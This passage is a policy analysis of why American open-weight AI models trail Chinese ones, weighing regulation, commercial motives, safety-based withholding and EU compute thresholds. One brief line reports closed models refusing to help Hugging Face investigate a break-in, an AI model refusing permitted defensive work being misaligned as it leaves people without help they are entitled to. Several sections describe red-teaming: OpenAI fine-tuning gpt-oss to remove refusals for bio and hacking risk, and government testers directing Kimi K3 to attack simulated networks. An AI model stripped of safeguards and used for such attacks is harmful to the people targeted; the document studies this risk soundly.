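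Their main remedy is a national open-weight initiative that would combine public computing power, shared facilities for evaluating models, legal access to American frontier models for training, and guaranteed purchases by federal agencies. These measures address a shortage of money and good teacher models.

### The policies developers do blame

Zuckerberg named the hurdles facing American open models in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published on 10 August 2026. Two of them concern open models in particular:

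- American labs must comply with "many additional restrictions on training data" that foreign labs don't face.
- Limits on distillation would stop American models from learning from other models, which he regards as basic to how open development works.

He also warned against any policy that slows American releases "even by a month", and complained that energy and data centres are harder to build in the United States than in China. Both points apply to American AI in general. He opposed restricting foreign open models and wanted to keep the export controls on chips.

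Zuckerberg didn't mention compute thresholds, and PPC Land, which counted which words his essay used, found no reference to the EU or its laws. He was writing mainly for Washington, which can't repeal a European law. But Congress could override California's and New York's frontier laws, and he didn't ask it to. His warning about delay fits the MONITOR Act much better than the AI Act or SB 53, neither of which makes a developer wait for permission.

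The restrictions on training data probably explain only a little of China's lead. Zuckerberg doesn't specify them, but copyright and privacy law apply to a lab whether or not it publishes its weights, and American closed models trained under the same laws are the best in the world. Data restrictions might matter more to companies with less money to buy data or defend lawsuits. They also led Meta to withhold an open multimodal Llama model from the EU in 2024. Chinese labs buy some of their data from American data-labelling firms, which earn about $500 million a year from them, according to a Forbes estimate that the committees cite but don't confirm.

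Limits on distillation are a more convincing handicap, though the government didn't create most of them. American labs forbid distillation in their terms of service, so an American start-up that complies can't train on the outputs of the best closed models, while Chinese rivals, if the accusations are true, have done so at industrial scale. This handicaps developers with no large model of their own, and it results from other American companies protecting their products. Uren observes that a legal framework for domestic distillation, which the House committees suggested, would horrify lobbyists for OpenAI and Anthropic.

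The export controls that Zuckerberg supports may have had more effect on open weights than anything he criticizes. They slowed Chinese labs, as he says, but they also made it harder for those labs to run large paid services, which made giving the weights away more attractive.

### Releases that nobody can plan around

The Manhattan Institute argues that a main reason developers choose Chinese models is that American companies release open models voluntarily and as one-offs, so nobody building a product can count on a successor. Release histories support this. OpenAI went almost six years without releasing an open-weight language model before gpt-oss, and Meta took 16 months to follow Llama 4 with Muse Glimmer.

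Irregular releases matter more when a model is hard to replace. A dependable series of upgrades would be very valuable for DoorDash's embedded model, which takes six months to replace, but of little value for the models DoorDash could drop almost at once. gpt-oss-120b became the most downloaded model of its size even though nobody had any assurance of a sequel. A strong one-off release can evidently win users, but it may not keep them.

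Leading labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes that any lab using it should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the labs' intellectual property. The institute believes that such models exist but concedes that the range meeting all three conditions is narrow.

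Epoch AI puts the best open models about three months behind the best closed ones, so a lab that published its flagship a year after launch would be offering a model about nine months behind the leading Chinese one. To beat the Chinese model, the lab would have to publish within about three months, while the flagship was still selling. Labs would more likely train separate models for release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Few companies will willingly make those free models good enough to compete with their own paid ones, and a release schedule can't force them to.

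The institute offers labs relief from antitrust law, not from the AI Act or SB 53, and asks them to accept a risk evaluation in return. This also suggests that it sees antitrust law as a bigger obstacle for labs than those AI rules.

### When business reasons and rules act together

Nearly all of this is compatible with the claim that rules deter companies from publishing open models, because companies consider sales, safety and legal risk together when they decide whether to publish. When the business reasons for and against publishing are close, a rule could still change the decision.

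Suppose that a company values the reputation, outside improvements and extra custom from an open release at *B*. It expects to lose *S* in sales, and the release adds *R* in legal cost and risk beyond what a closed release would have. The company publishes if

*B* > *S* + *R*

The rule changes the decision only if *B* is bigger than *S* but smaller than *S* + *R*. If *B* is $50 million, *S* is $45 million and *R* is $10 million, the company would publish without the rule but not with it. If *S* is $500 million instead, the company keeps the model closed with or without the rule. In the United States *R* may even be negative, because the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

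OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models, so their decisions to keep those models closed are poor evidence of a rule's effect. Companies that don't sell access to their models provide much better evidence. Meta was one until recently, and Nvidia gains from open models because people need chips to run them. If companies like these publish small models but withhold large ones, lost sales are probably not the reason.

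Retired models offer another test of the purely commercial explanation. A lab earns little from a model it has replaced, so *S* is close to zero. The fear of distillation should fade too, since Chinese open models soon catch up with an old American one. xAI published a retired Grok model in August 2025, but most leading labs don't publish theirs. The reason might be safety, trade secrets in the model's design, or the work of preparing a release that nobody will pay for. It might also be legal risk, so the purely commercial explanation is weakest for retired models.

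Cases where the rules changed but the business didn't, or the reverse, would also help separate the effects of the two. Eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties, Meta announced that it would open Muse Spark 1.2. If fear of the Act had kept Spark closed in April, that was an odd time to reverse the decision. A shift in Meta's commercial plans explains the reversal better.

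The most direct evidence would be the developers' own records from the time. The House committees obtained internal evaluations and written answers from companies that had chosen Chinese models. Similar requests to Meta, OpenAI and Google about releases they had considered and dropped would show whether any of them had estimated *R*, and whether it was large enough to matter.

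## The case that some weights are withheld because release is dangerous

A third explanation is that developers withheld some American weights because they thought them too dangerous to publish. People who take this view agree with critics of the rules that nobody can recall published weights. But they conclude that a developer should find out what a model could do for an attacker before releasing it, and that some models will fail that test. On this view, a law that slows the release of such a model is working as intended.

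The clearest measurements of the danger concern hacking. In the summer of 2026, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. TechInformed reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers judged that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had directed it and given it initial access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the testers, sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in such models, according to The Decoder.

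### How OpenAI misused its own model before release

A developer that tests only the model it plans to publish learns little about what attackers could turn it into. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and then to be as useful as possible for biological threats or for hacking (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release these copies.

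OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the tests addressed two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both. The retrained model refused almost nothing and was otherwise about as capable as before, so the refusals offered little protection. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology or hacking. It beat o3, a closed model also below High, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly equalled o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1. Its hacking hardly improved,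 and without hints neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks OpenAI tried.

The comparison with Chinese models probably somewhat overstates the new risk from gpt-oss, because only gpt-oss had the extra training. The Chinese models would probably have scored higher with it too. The more serious doubt is about the first question, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better data and tools might have drawn more out of the model, and attackers have as long as they like to find them.

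They also identify a weakness in the second question. If developers compare each model only with the best open one so far, every release can pass while open models as a group become dangerous. For example, if each new model scores three points above the last, the best open model will be 30 points better after ten releases, though no single release looked like a big step. So developers also have to assess absolute ability, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High.

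OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it had launched that July, as High capability in biology. It kept the riskier model on its own servers and released the weights of the weaker one. Commercial motives would also explain this choice, since the better model is the one worth selling.

### Meta's two verdicts on Muse Spark

Meta's first Muse Spark is the best documented case of an American developer linking a closed release to danger. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would materially help an attacker. It then added refusals, systems to detect and deter persistent abusers, and monitoring of suspicious behaviour over longer periods, and judged the remaining risk acceptable for use inside its own assistant.

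None of these safeguards reliably survives an open release, so publishing the weights would have given people something close to the "high risk" version. Alexandr Wang made much the same argument in June. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that Spark had set off internal alerts, including some about biological risks. Wang said a company has many ways to reduce such risks in its own product, but that it is "much harder to do that when you open-source the model".

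Meta's own figures complicate this. It compared Spark with three unnamed open models on the practical obstacles to carrying out a chemical or biological attack. Spark scored 66.7 on the chemical tests, against 53.3 for the best open model. The best open model was ahead on the biological tests, 56.3 to 50, and both scored 92 on carrying out an operation. So someone had already published weights about as capable as Spark's in biology, and a company asking only OpenAI's second question might well have released Spark.

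On 15 October Meta published an open-weight version, after giving it extra safety training. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". How the model performs once users have undone that training matters more than this result. Meta published test results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report soon, so people could download the weights before they could read the full case for releasing them. Meta judged the April model under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and the October one under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the two verdicts may not rest on the same criteria.

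Three days earlier Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, quotes Wang as saying "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models" because of "both safety and capabilities". It isn't clear what he meant by capabilities, but he may have meant the model's value to competitors. Five weeks before, Mark Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that it was quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and then hold them back. He may have meant withholding them even from customers, which would make the two remarks compatible.

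### Taking the skill out instead

A developer who can't rely on refusals can try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text. According to The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in the text and practice tasks it used at this stage and removed it, but kept general coding.

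Moonshot then measured how much the removal had reduced the model's abilities, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls its account frank and unusual for a model launch. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the published model scored 81%, while a similar version without the removal scored 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the gain over the previous model and published the rest.

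Whether that is enough depends on the standard. Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That standard is looser than OpenAI's because the absolute frontier includes closed American models. An open model can trail those models and still be far better than anything attackers could previously run unsupervised.

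Removing training data doesn't always work, either. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained on the full data. Moonshot's comparison is better controlled because it used two versions of one model.

Moonshot may also have had the law in mind. The week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Moonshot had almost certainly chosen its training data by then, but it could have expected the proposal.

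### When a rule and a developer's caution agree

Suppose again that a company publishes when the benefit *B* of an open release exceeds lost sales *S* plus the legal cost and risk *R*. A cautious developer also counts *D*, the harm it expects from publishing, and releases the weights only if

*B* > *S* + *D* + *R*

In the earlier example, *B* was $50 million, *S* was $45 million and *R* was $10 million, and the rule stopped the release. If the developer also puts *D* at $20 million, it keeps the weights private with or without the rule. A critic counting unpublished models could still blame the rule for this one, but repealing the rule would not lead the developer to release it.

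*R* is also smaller for a company that already does what the rule requires. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing and risk mitigation, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) already commits the company to evaluating frontier models against its own standards "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models". If a developer would employ eight of its ten evaluation specialists without the rule, the rule adds some reporting and two salaries, which come to about $600,000 a year at the pay assumed earlier.

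A critic can reply that companies run these tests because they expect rules. Meta published that commitment three months after SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, so the law may be partly responsible for it. OpenAI's tests are better evidence of voluntary caution because they came before SB 53, when the AI Act's duties had barely begun and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

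Developers' own caution is limited because most of the damage from an attack falls on strangers. A developer's *D* covers lawsuits, embarrassment and perhaps conscience. Suppose it puts *D* at $2 million when the expected harm to everyone is $100 million. With the other figures unchanged, it would publish without a rule (50 is more than 47) and hold back with one (50 is less than 57). In this case the deterrence claim is true, and the rule has prevented a release that would have harmed the public far more than it benefited the company.

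So proof that a rule stopped a release wouldn't show that the rule was bad. A good rule stops dangerous models and lets harmless ones through, and compute alone is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The filtered and unfiltered versions of K3.1 Pro presumably took about the same compute, but one was clearly better at hacking. Rules that use a compute threshold only to decide who must run tests are more likely to distinguish such models.

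The danger of release is a poor explanation for China taking the lead in open-weight models in 2025. gpt-oss was about as capable as the best open models of that summer, and it stayed below OpenAI's High capability threshold even after OpenAI had trained it for misuse. American developers could safely have released many competitive models. Danger better explains why developers kept their flagship models closed from mid-2025 onwards, but even then they often released the weights of models they had tested, as with gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open.

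### Objections, and how supporters of restraint answer them

Withholding an American model's weights adds little safety if attackers can download an equally good model from a Chinese company. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would beat the best Western one. Withholding a model weaker than those protects nobody, and most supporters of restraint should accept this, since OpenAI's second question takes it into account.

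The case for withholding weights concerns the most capable closed models, which no open model has yet matched at hacking. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI estimated in July that leading open models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. How the newest models compare is less certain. NIST, the American standards agency, gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error than other models because its estimate comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

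Defenders can use even a few months' delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which it considered too dangerous for general release, to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. The partners could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Publishing the weights would have given attackers the model at the same time.

Others suspect that safety is an excuse. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asks whether talk of danger is marketing, or a cover story for lacking the computing power to serve such models to the public, and who benefits when a few dominant companies control access. The suspicion is reasonable because withholding a flagship model's weights serves both safety and profit. Supporters of restraint can point to cases where a company accepted a disadvantage for the sake of caution,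 such as Moonshot publishing a worse hacking score than it could have had. But if safety is a pretext, companies are keeping weights closed to protect sales rather than because of the rules, so the objection doesn't support the claim that the rules deter open releases.

The objection that open weights help defenders is harder to answer. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, so it used an open one instead. A programme for 50 large partners doesn't help the thousands of smaller organisations outside it. Finding a flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so when Moonshot filtered out hacking data, it probably made K3.1 Pro less useful to defenders too.

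Supporters of restraint can partly answer this objection by delaying a release instead of refusing it, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests. Defenders who qualify get early access, and everyone else gets the weights once the worst flaws have fixes. Delay suits models that are dangerous mainly because they can exploit software flaws that people can patch. It does much less to reduce biological risks, which software updates can't remove.

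## Whether the thresholds reach the models people download

About three-quarters of open-model downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion weights, none of which was trained with close to 10^25 FLOP. This seriously weakens the deterrence claim, because a compute threshold can hold back a release only if the model exceeds it or depends on another model that does.

### Where the downloads go

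Lambert and Brand sort the models they track into seven classes by number of weights. Models with 7 to 9 billion weights drew 33.8% of all downloads, more than any other class, and those with 1 to 5 billion came close behind. Alibaba owes its lead to these small models, with 44% of the downloads of models under 10 billion weights. The six small Qwen3 models that together matched the downloads of six organisations in February 2026 each have 8 billion weights or fewer.

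Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026. Those 70 models had about 2.35 billion downloads. By Epoch AI's estimates, only four of them took more than 10^25 FLOP to train: two versions of Llama 3.1 405B and two of Mistral Large 2. Those four had 34.4 million downloads, or 1.5% of the total. Some of the largest recent Chinese models may also have taken more than 10^25 FLOP, but even if every listed model above 250 billion weights did, the share would be only 5.5%. The true share is probably lower still, because the lists stop at tenth place and the models just below it have far more downloads in the small classes than in the large ones.

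Large models matter more if one counts the text that models process. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, most of which are known for large models. Whether the thresholds reach models like these depends on how much compute was used to train them, which is hard to judge from a model's size.

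### Six operations per weight per token

The European Commission gives developers a simple formula for estimating training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Processing the token takes two, because the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust each weight afterwards takes about four more.

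The formula is for dense models, which use every weight to process every token. Many recent models instead use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through a small part of the network. For these, P should count only the active weights, those used to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but only 37 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of about 18.

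The formula gives very different results for models that people often mention together:

- **Llama 3.1 405B** is dense, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Meta's own paper gives the same figure, according to the database *Compute-intensive models*.
- **DeepSeek-V3** took 14.8 trillion tokens. 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold.
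- **A dense model with 8 billion weights**, the most popular size, would reach 10^25 only after about 208 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion.

The smallest popular models do cross the AI Act's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. One of the Commission's worked examples is an unnamed model with 600 million weights and 36 trillion training tokens, figures that fit Qwen3-0.6B, the most downloaded model in its class. The example's training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. At that level, a properly licensed open model has only the copyright and training-summary duties. If these duties deter American developers from making small open models, the 10^25 threshold is not the cause.

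Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open model when Meta released it, is close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Training a model of that size would reach 10^25 FLOP after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta has not published an exact token count, but the AI Act required it to publish a rough one. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark lists text, images and video, and audio each in the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens".

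That makes at least 30 trillion tokens. If the open version has the same design and data, and every token went through the main network once, the total is at least 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Muse Spark Open probably crosses the threshold, since a third more tokens or a fairly heavy round of further training would be enough. But the audio may have gone through a separate, smaller network, which would lower the figure.

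### What the simple formula leaves out

The formula suits a single long training run, but the 10^25 threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which includes everything that improves the model's abilities before release. Fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by another model or an earlier version of the same one) both count. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only the compute that directly adjusts the weights.

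Generating synthetic data can add a lot to the compute that counts toward a threshold. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes six. If the samples are equally long, generating 100 and training on ten takes about 260 units of compute, against 60 for the training alone. Reinforcement learning has a similar structure, since the model attempts problems many times and training rewards its successes. Developers use it to produce "reasoning" models like R1.

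Even so, accounting for this omission doesn't support the deterrence claim for the models of early 2025. To raise DeepSeek-V3's training compute from 3.3 × 10^24 to 10^25 operations, DeepSeek would have had to generate and train on about 23 trillion more tokens, one and a half times as many as in its main run. It published R1, which it built from V3 by reinforcement learning, less than a month after V3. The simple formula is less reliable for models from 2026, because developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

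The Commission leaves several things out of the total:

- testing the model, including adversarial testing
- research that only teaches the researchers something, and failed experiments
- training helper models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- training the teacher model used in distillation

Developers can't reduce their FLOP total by using less precise arithmetic, because every operation counts the same. But their estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

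### Which open models cross the line

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, after searching the leading labs' releases, benchmark rankings and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face. Only four were open-weight: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, xAI's Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2. Four of the 33 were Chinese models from ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and none were from Qwen or DeepSeek.

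The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with others that apply the Commission's formulas to what developers have disclosed. The token count of 13 trillion for Google's Gemma 2 27B comes from Tramel, who tracks the data that developers use for pretraining. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI disclosed 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 instead of a token count. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Using the speed and 50% utilisation from the Commission's H100 example, training gpt-oss-120b took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

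| Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Highest threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | US | 7.2 × 10^23 | Epoch AI | None above 10^23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | US | 2.1 × 10^24 | Tramel's token count | None above 10^23 |
| Llama 3 70B | US | 6.3 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | None above 10^23 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | US | 1.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | 10^25 |
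| Grok-2 | US | 3.0 × 10^25 | Epoch AI | 10^25 |
| Llama 4 Scout | US | 4.1 × 10^24 | Meta's token count | None above 10^23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 2.2 × 10^24 | Meta's token count | None above 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | 3.7 × 10^24 | OpenAI's chip-hours | None above 10^23 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | At least 7.6 × 10^24 | Meta's data summary | Probably 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | China | 1.0 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | None above 10^23 |
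| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 7.9 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | None above 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek's token count | None above 10^23 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 4.8 × 10^24 | Alibaba's token count | None above 10^23 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 3.0 × 10^24 | Moonshot's token count | None above 10^23 |
| Kimi K3 | China | Unknown | Size | Probably 10^25 |

None of these models is known to have crossed 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model of any kind to do so, in February 2025. Muse Spark Open would have to be trained on nearly 400 trillion tokens to reach it. The state laws' threshold can therefore have deterred only developers who planned an open-weight model far larger than any released so far.

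The 10^25 column is more favourable to the critics. Among models from 2024 and 2025, the largest American open models crossed the EU's threshold and the best Chinese ones stayed below it, even though the law doesn't distinguish between countries. This is mostly because Chinese labs have fewer chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* explains that Chinese labs partly make up for this by using a larger share of their chips for training, since AI use took off later in China and fewer customers compete for the chips.

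But an American developer didn't have to cross that line to compete. DeepSeek-V3 overtook the best American open model on Arena in December 2024 with less than a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The models that gave DeepSeek its peak share of OpenRouter tokens in June 2025 took about a third of 10^25 FLOP in their main training run. OpenAI then showed with gpt-oss-120b that an American company could do the same. So for the period in which China took the lead, the claim that a rule applied to the missing American models is very weak, because the models that would have competed best with Qwen and DeepSeek were well below the threshold.

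The argument is stronger for 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen 3.8 the same week, according to the investor Tunguz. If K3 has the same proportion of active weights as DeepSeek-V3, training it would reach 10^25 FLOP after 11 trillion tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3. Even if only 3% of its weights are active, it would take 20 trillion tokens, which is now an ordinary amount.

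It is less clear whether the largest American releases of the year cross the EU threshold. If about 5% of their weights are active, as in Muse Spark Open, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling would cross it after training on about 34 trillion tokens and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra after about 58 trillion. An American developer that wants to match K3 by training at a similar scale now has to plan for the EU's heavier duties. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3, a successor to the version it had promised to open, it had not decided whether to publish the weights. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* calls that "also a compliance decision" in Europe, because the open-source exemption does not cover frontier releases. However, Meta already offers Muse Spark in Europe as a closed model, so most of the heavier duties apply to it either way.

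### Looking for models that stop just short

The table does not show the cluster of American open models just below 10^25 FLOP that would appear if developers were avoiding the threshold. The nearest American model below it with a firm estimate is Llama 3 70B, at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta followed it with a related model trained with almost four times the threshold. The nearest from any country is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

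There is no gap just above the threshold either. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 large models it lists, and six of those fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. They include Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Inflection-2, for which Inflection AI itself reported 1.0 × 10^25. But all six are closed models trained before the AI Act's duties applied, so they are weak evidence of what open-weight developers have done since.

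The data are also too rough to rule out a small cluster of models just below the threshold. Epoch AI lists 22 more models that it thinks fall below 10^25 but can't confidently exclude. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks. It put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25, nearly twice the true figure, which is below the threshold. Errors of that size could easily hide a deliberate decision to stop training an American model at 9 × 10^24. The 30% margin makes a cluster even harder to detect, since a developer could report 9.9 × 10^24 for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

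A developer might also stay under the threshold by changing its model's design. Llama 4 Maverick has about as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, but only 17 billion of its 400 billion are active, as The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold* explains. The training compute for Meta's largest open release therefore fell about 17-fold from one generation to the next. Meta probably didn't choose this mixture-of-experts design to avoid the threshold, because it also announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch AI put at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about five times the threshold, while it was still in training. Mixture-of-experts models are also much cheaper to run, which is reason enough to adopt the design, and DeepSeek had done so without any European rule to avoid.

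### When a small model learns from a large one

The critics' best reply is that a rule that discourages very large models could also affect the small models distilled from them. Whether it does depends on how the law treats the compute used to train the larger model, and on whether that model has to be public.

The Commission's guidelines settle most of the legal question. A developer need not count the compute used to train a teacher model, but must count the compute the teacher uses to generate training material for the new model, unless that material is public.

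Meta built the 30-billion-weight Muse Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version. In an account carried by IT-Online, Meta says it first trained Glimmer on the probabilities that Spark assigns to each possible next fragment of text. It then trained the model on longer documents and records of software agents at work, and finished with fine-tuning, further distillation and reinforcement learning.

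Meta hasn't said how many tokens the first stage used. If it used 15 trillion, about as many as Llama 3 was trained on, training Glimmer's 29.6 billion weights would take 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Running Spark over the same text, at two operations per token for each of its 42 billion active weights, would add about 1.3 × 10^24. The total of about 4 × 10^24 would be well below the threshold. If Meta also had to count Spark's own training, at least 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, Glimmer would probably exceed it. The exclusion for teachers therefore keeps Glimmer out of the systemic-risk class.

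The Commission doesn't say whether a teacher's probabilities are "synthetic data" in the same sense as its written answers. They probably count toward the threshold, because the Commission's general rule is to count everything that contributes to a model's abilities. If they do, Glimmer would cross the threshold at 38 trillion tokens instead of 56 trillion. Both figures are far more than a model of its size is usually trained on.

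The other detail is what counts as one model. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and it lists distillation, compression and merging as techniques that make models hard to tell apart. On a broad reading, Glimmer could count as a late stage of Muse Spark and fall under the same duties. That reading seems wrong, because the Commission says a model's life begins with its main training run, and Glimmer had its own. The rule for teachers would also lose much of its point if every model distilled in-house inherited its teacher's status. A compressed copy of Spark would clearly still be Spark. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a case like Glimmer, so a cautious lawyer might still raise the broad reading.

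The practical part of the argument is weaker than the legal one, because a company can train an open model with a teacher model that it keeps closed, as Meta did with Glimmer and Muse Spark. Meta had earlier used Behemoth, which it never released, to help train Llama 4 Maverick. Glimmer is also competitive. In Meta's own tests, it beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on 12 of 22 measures of ability, although it lost on some that matter to developers, such as operating a computer and using a command line.

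Small developers need a public teacher model, and for most of 2025 the most important one for them was DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek used it to retrain a 32-billion-weight Qwen model and a 70-billion-weight Llama, and by May 2026 these two had 29.3 million downloads, more than R1's 24.8 million. This supports the critics' view that a strong open model helps developers make better small ones. But R1 was built from a model whose main training run used a third of 10^25 FLOP, so an American company could have published an equally useful teacher without reaching the threshold.

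That may no longer be true. If training K3 took more than 10^25 FLOP, the best open teacher is now probably above the threshold, and an American rival probably would be too. The claim then holds in a weaker form, since a start-up that wants the best available teacher will choose a Chinese one if American labs decide that a free release isn't worth the trouble of meeting the European duties. But no one has yet shown that any lab has decided this, and American labs' usual ban on distilling their closed models is a much more obvious obstacle for such a start-up.

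### How much a flagship does for its family

A large model may also increase downloads of smaller models in the same family, because developers read about the flagship and then download the version that fits on their own computer. If so, a company that lost its flagship to regulation would also lose many downloads of its small models.

The Llama family gives some support to the idea that a large model's reputation draws users to smaller ones. Meta led the world in new derivatives in the second half of 2024, just after it released Llama 3.1, whose flagship was the 405B model. But the 8B model in the same release was very good for its size. It has 152.4 million downloads, about six times as many as the two 405B versions together, and the counts don't show how many of its users came because of the larger model. Llama 4 is a clearer case of a bad reputation driving users away. Critics dismissed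 it, and Meta's share on OpenRouter fell to zero, but both published Llama 4 models were far below 10^25 FLOP, so no threshold hurt Meta there. Meta's older small models kept about 10% of new derivatives.

Other companies show that a model maker can be known for a large open model without getting many downloads, and can get many downloads without being known for one. Lambert and Brand point out that MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are known for large, near-frontier open models but have only a fraction of the leaders' downloads. Alibaba leads even though it has kept its largest Qwen models closed since early 2025. OpenAI's reputation came from ChatGPT, a closed product, and it had no current family of open models when it released gpt-oss. Yet within ten months the smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, became the most downloaded model of its size, with 68.3 million downloads.

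DeepSeek is the best counterexample, with a few large models accounting for most of its 128.2 million downloads by January 2026. That total was still less than a seventh of what Qwen reached two months later. R1's fame probably also helped spread the smaller models that DeepSeek built on Qwen and Llama.

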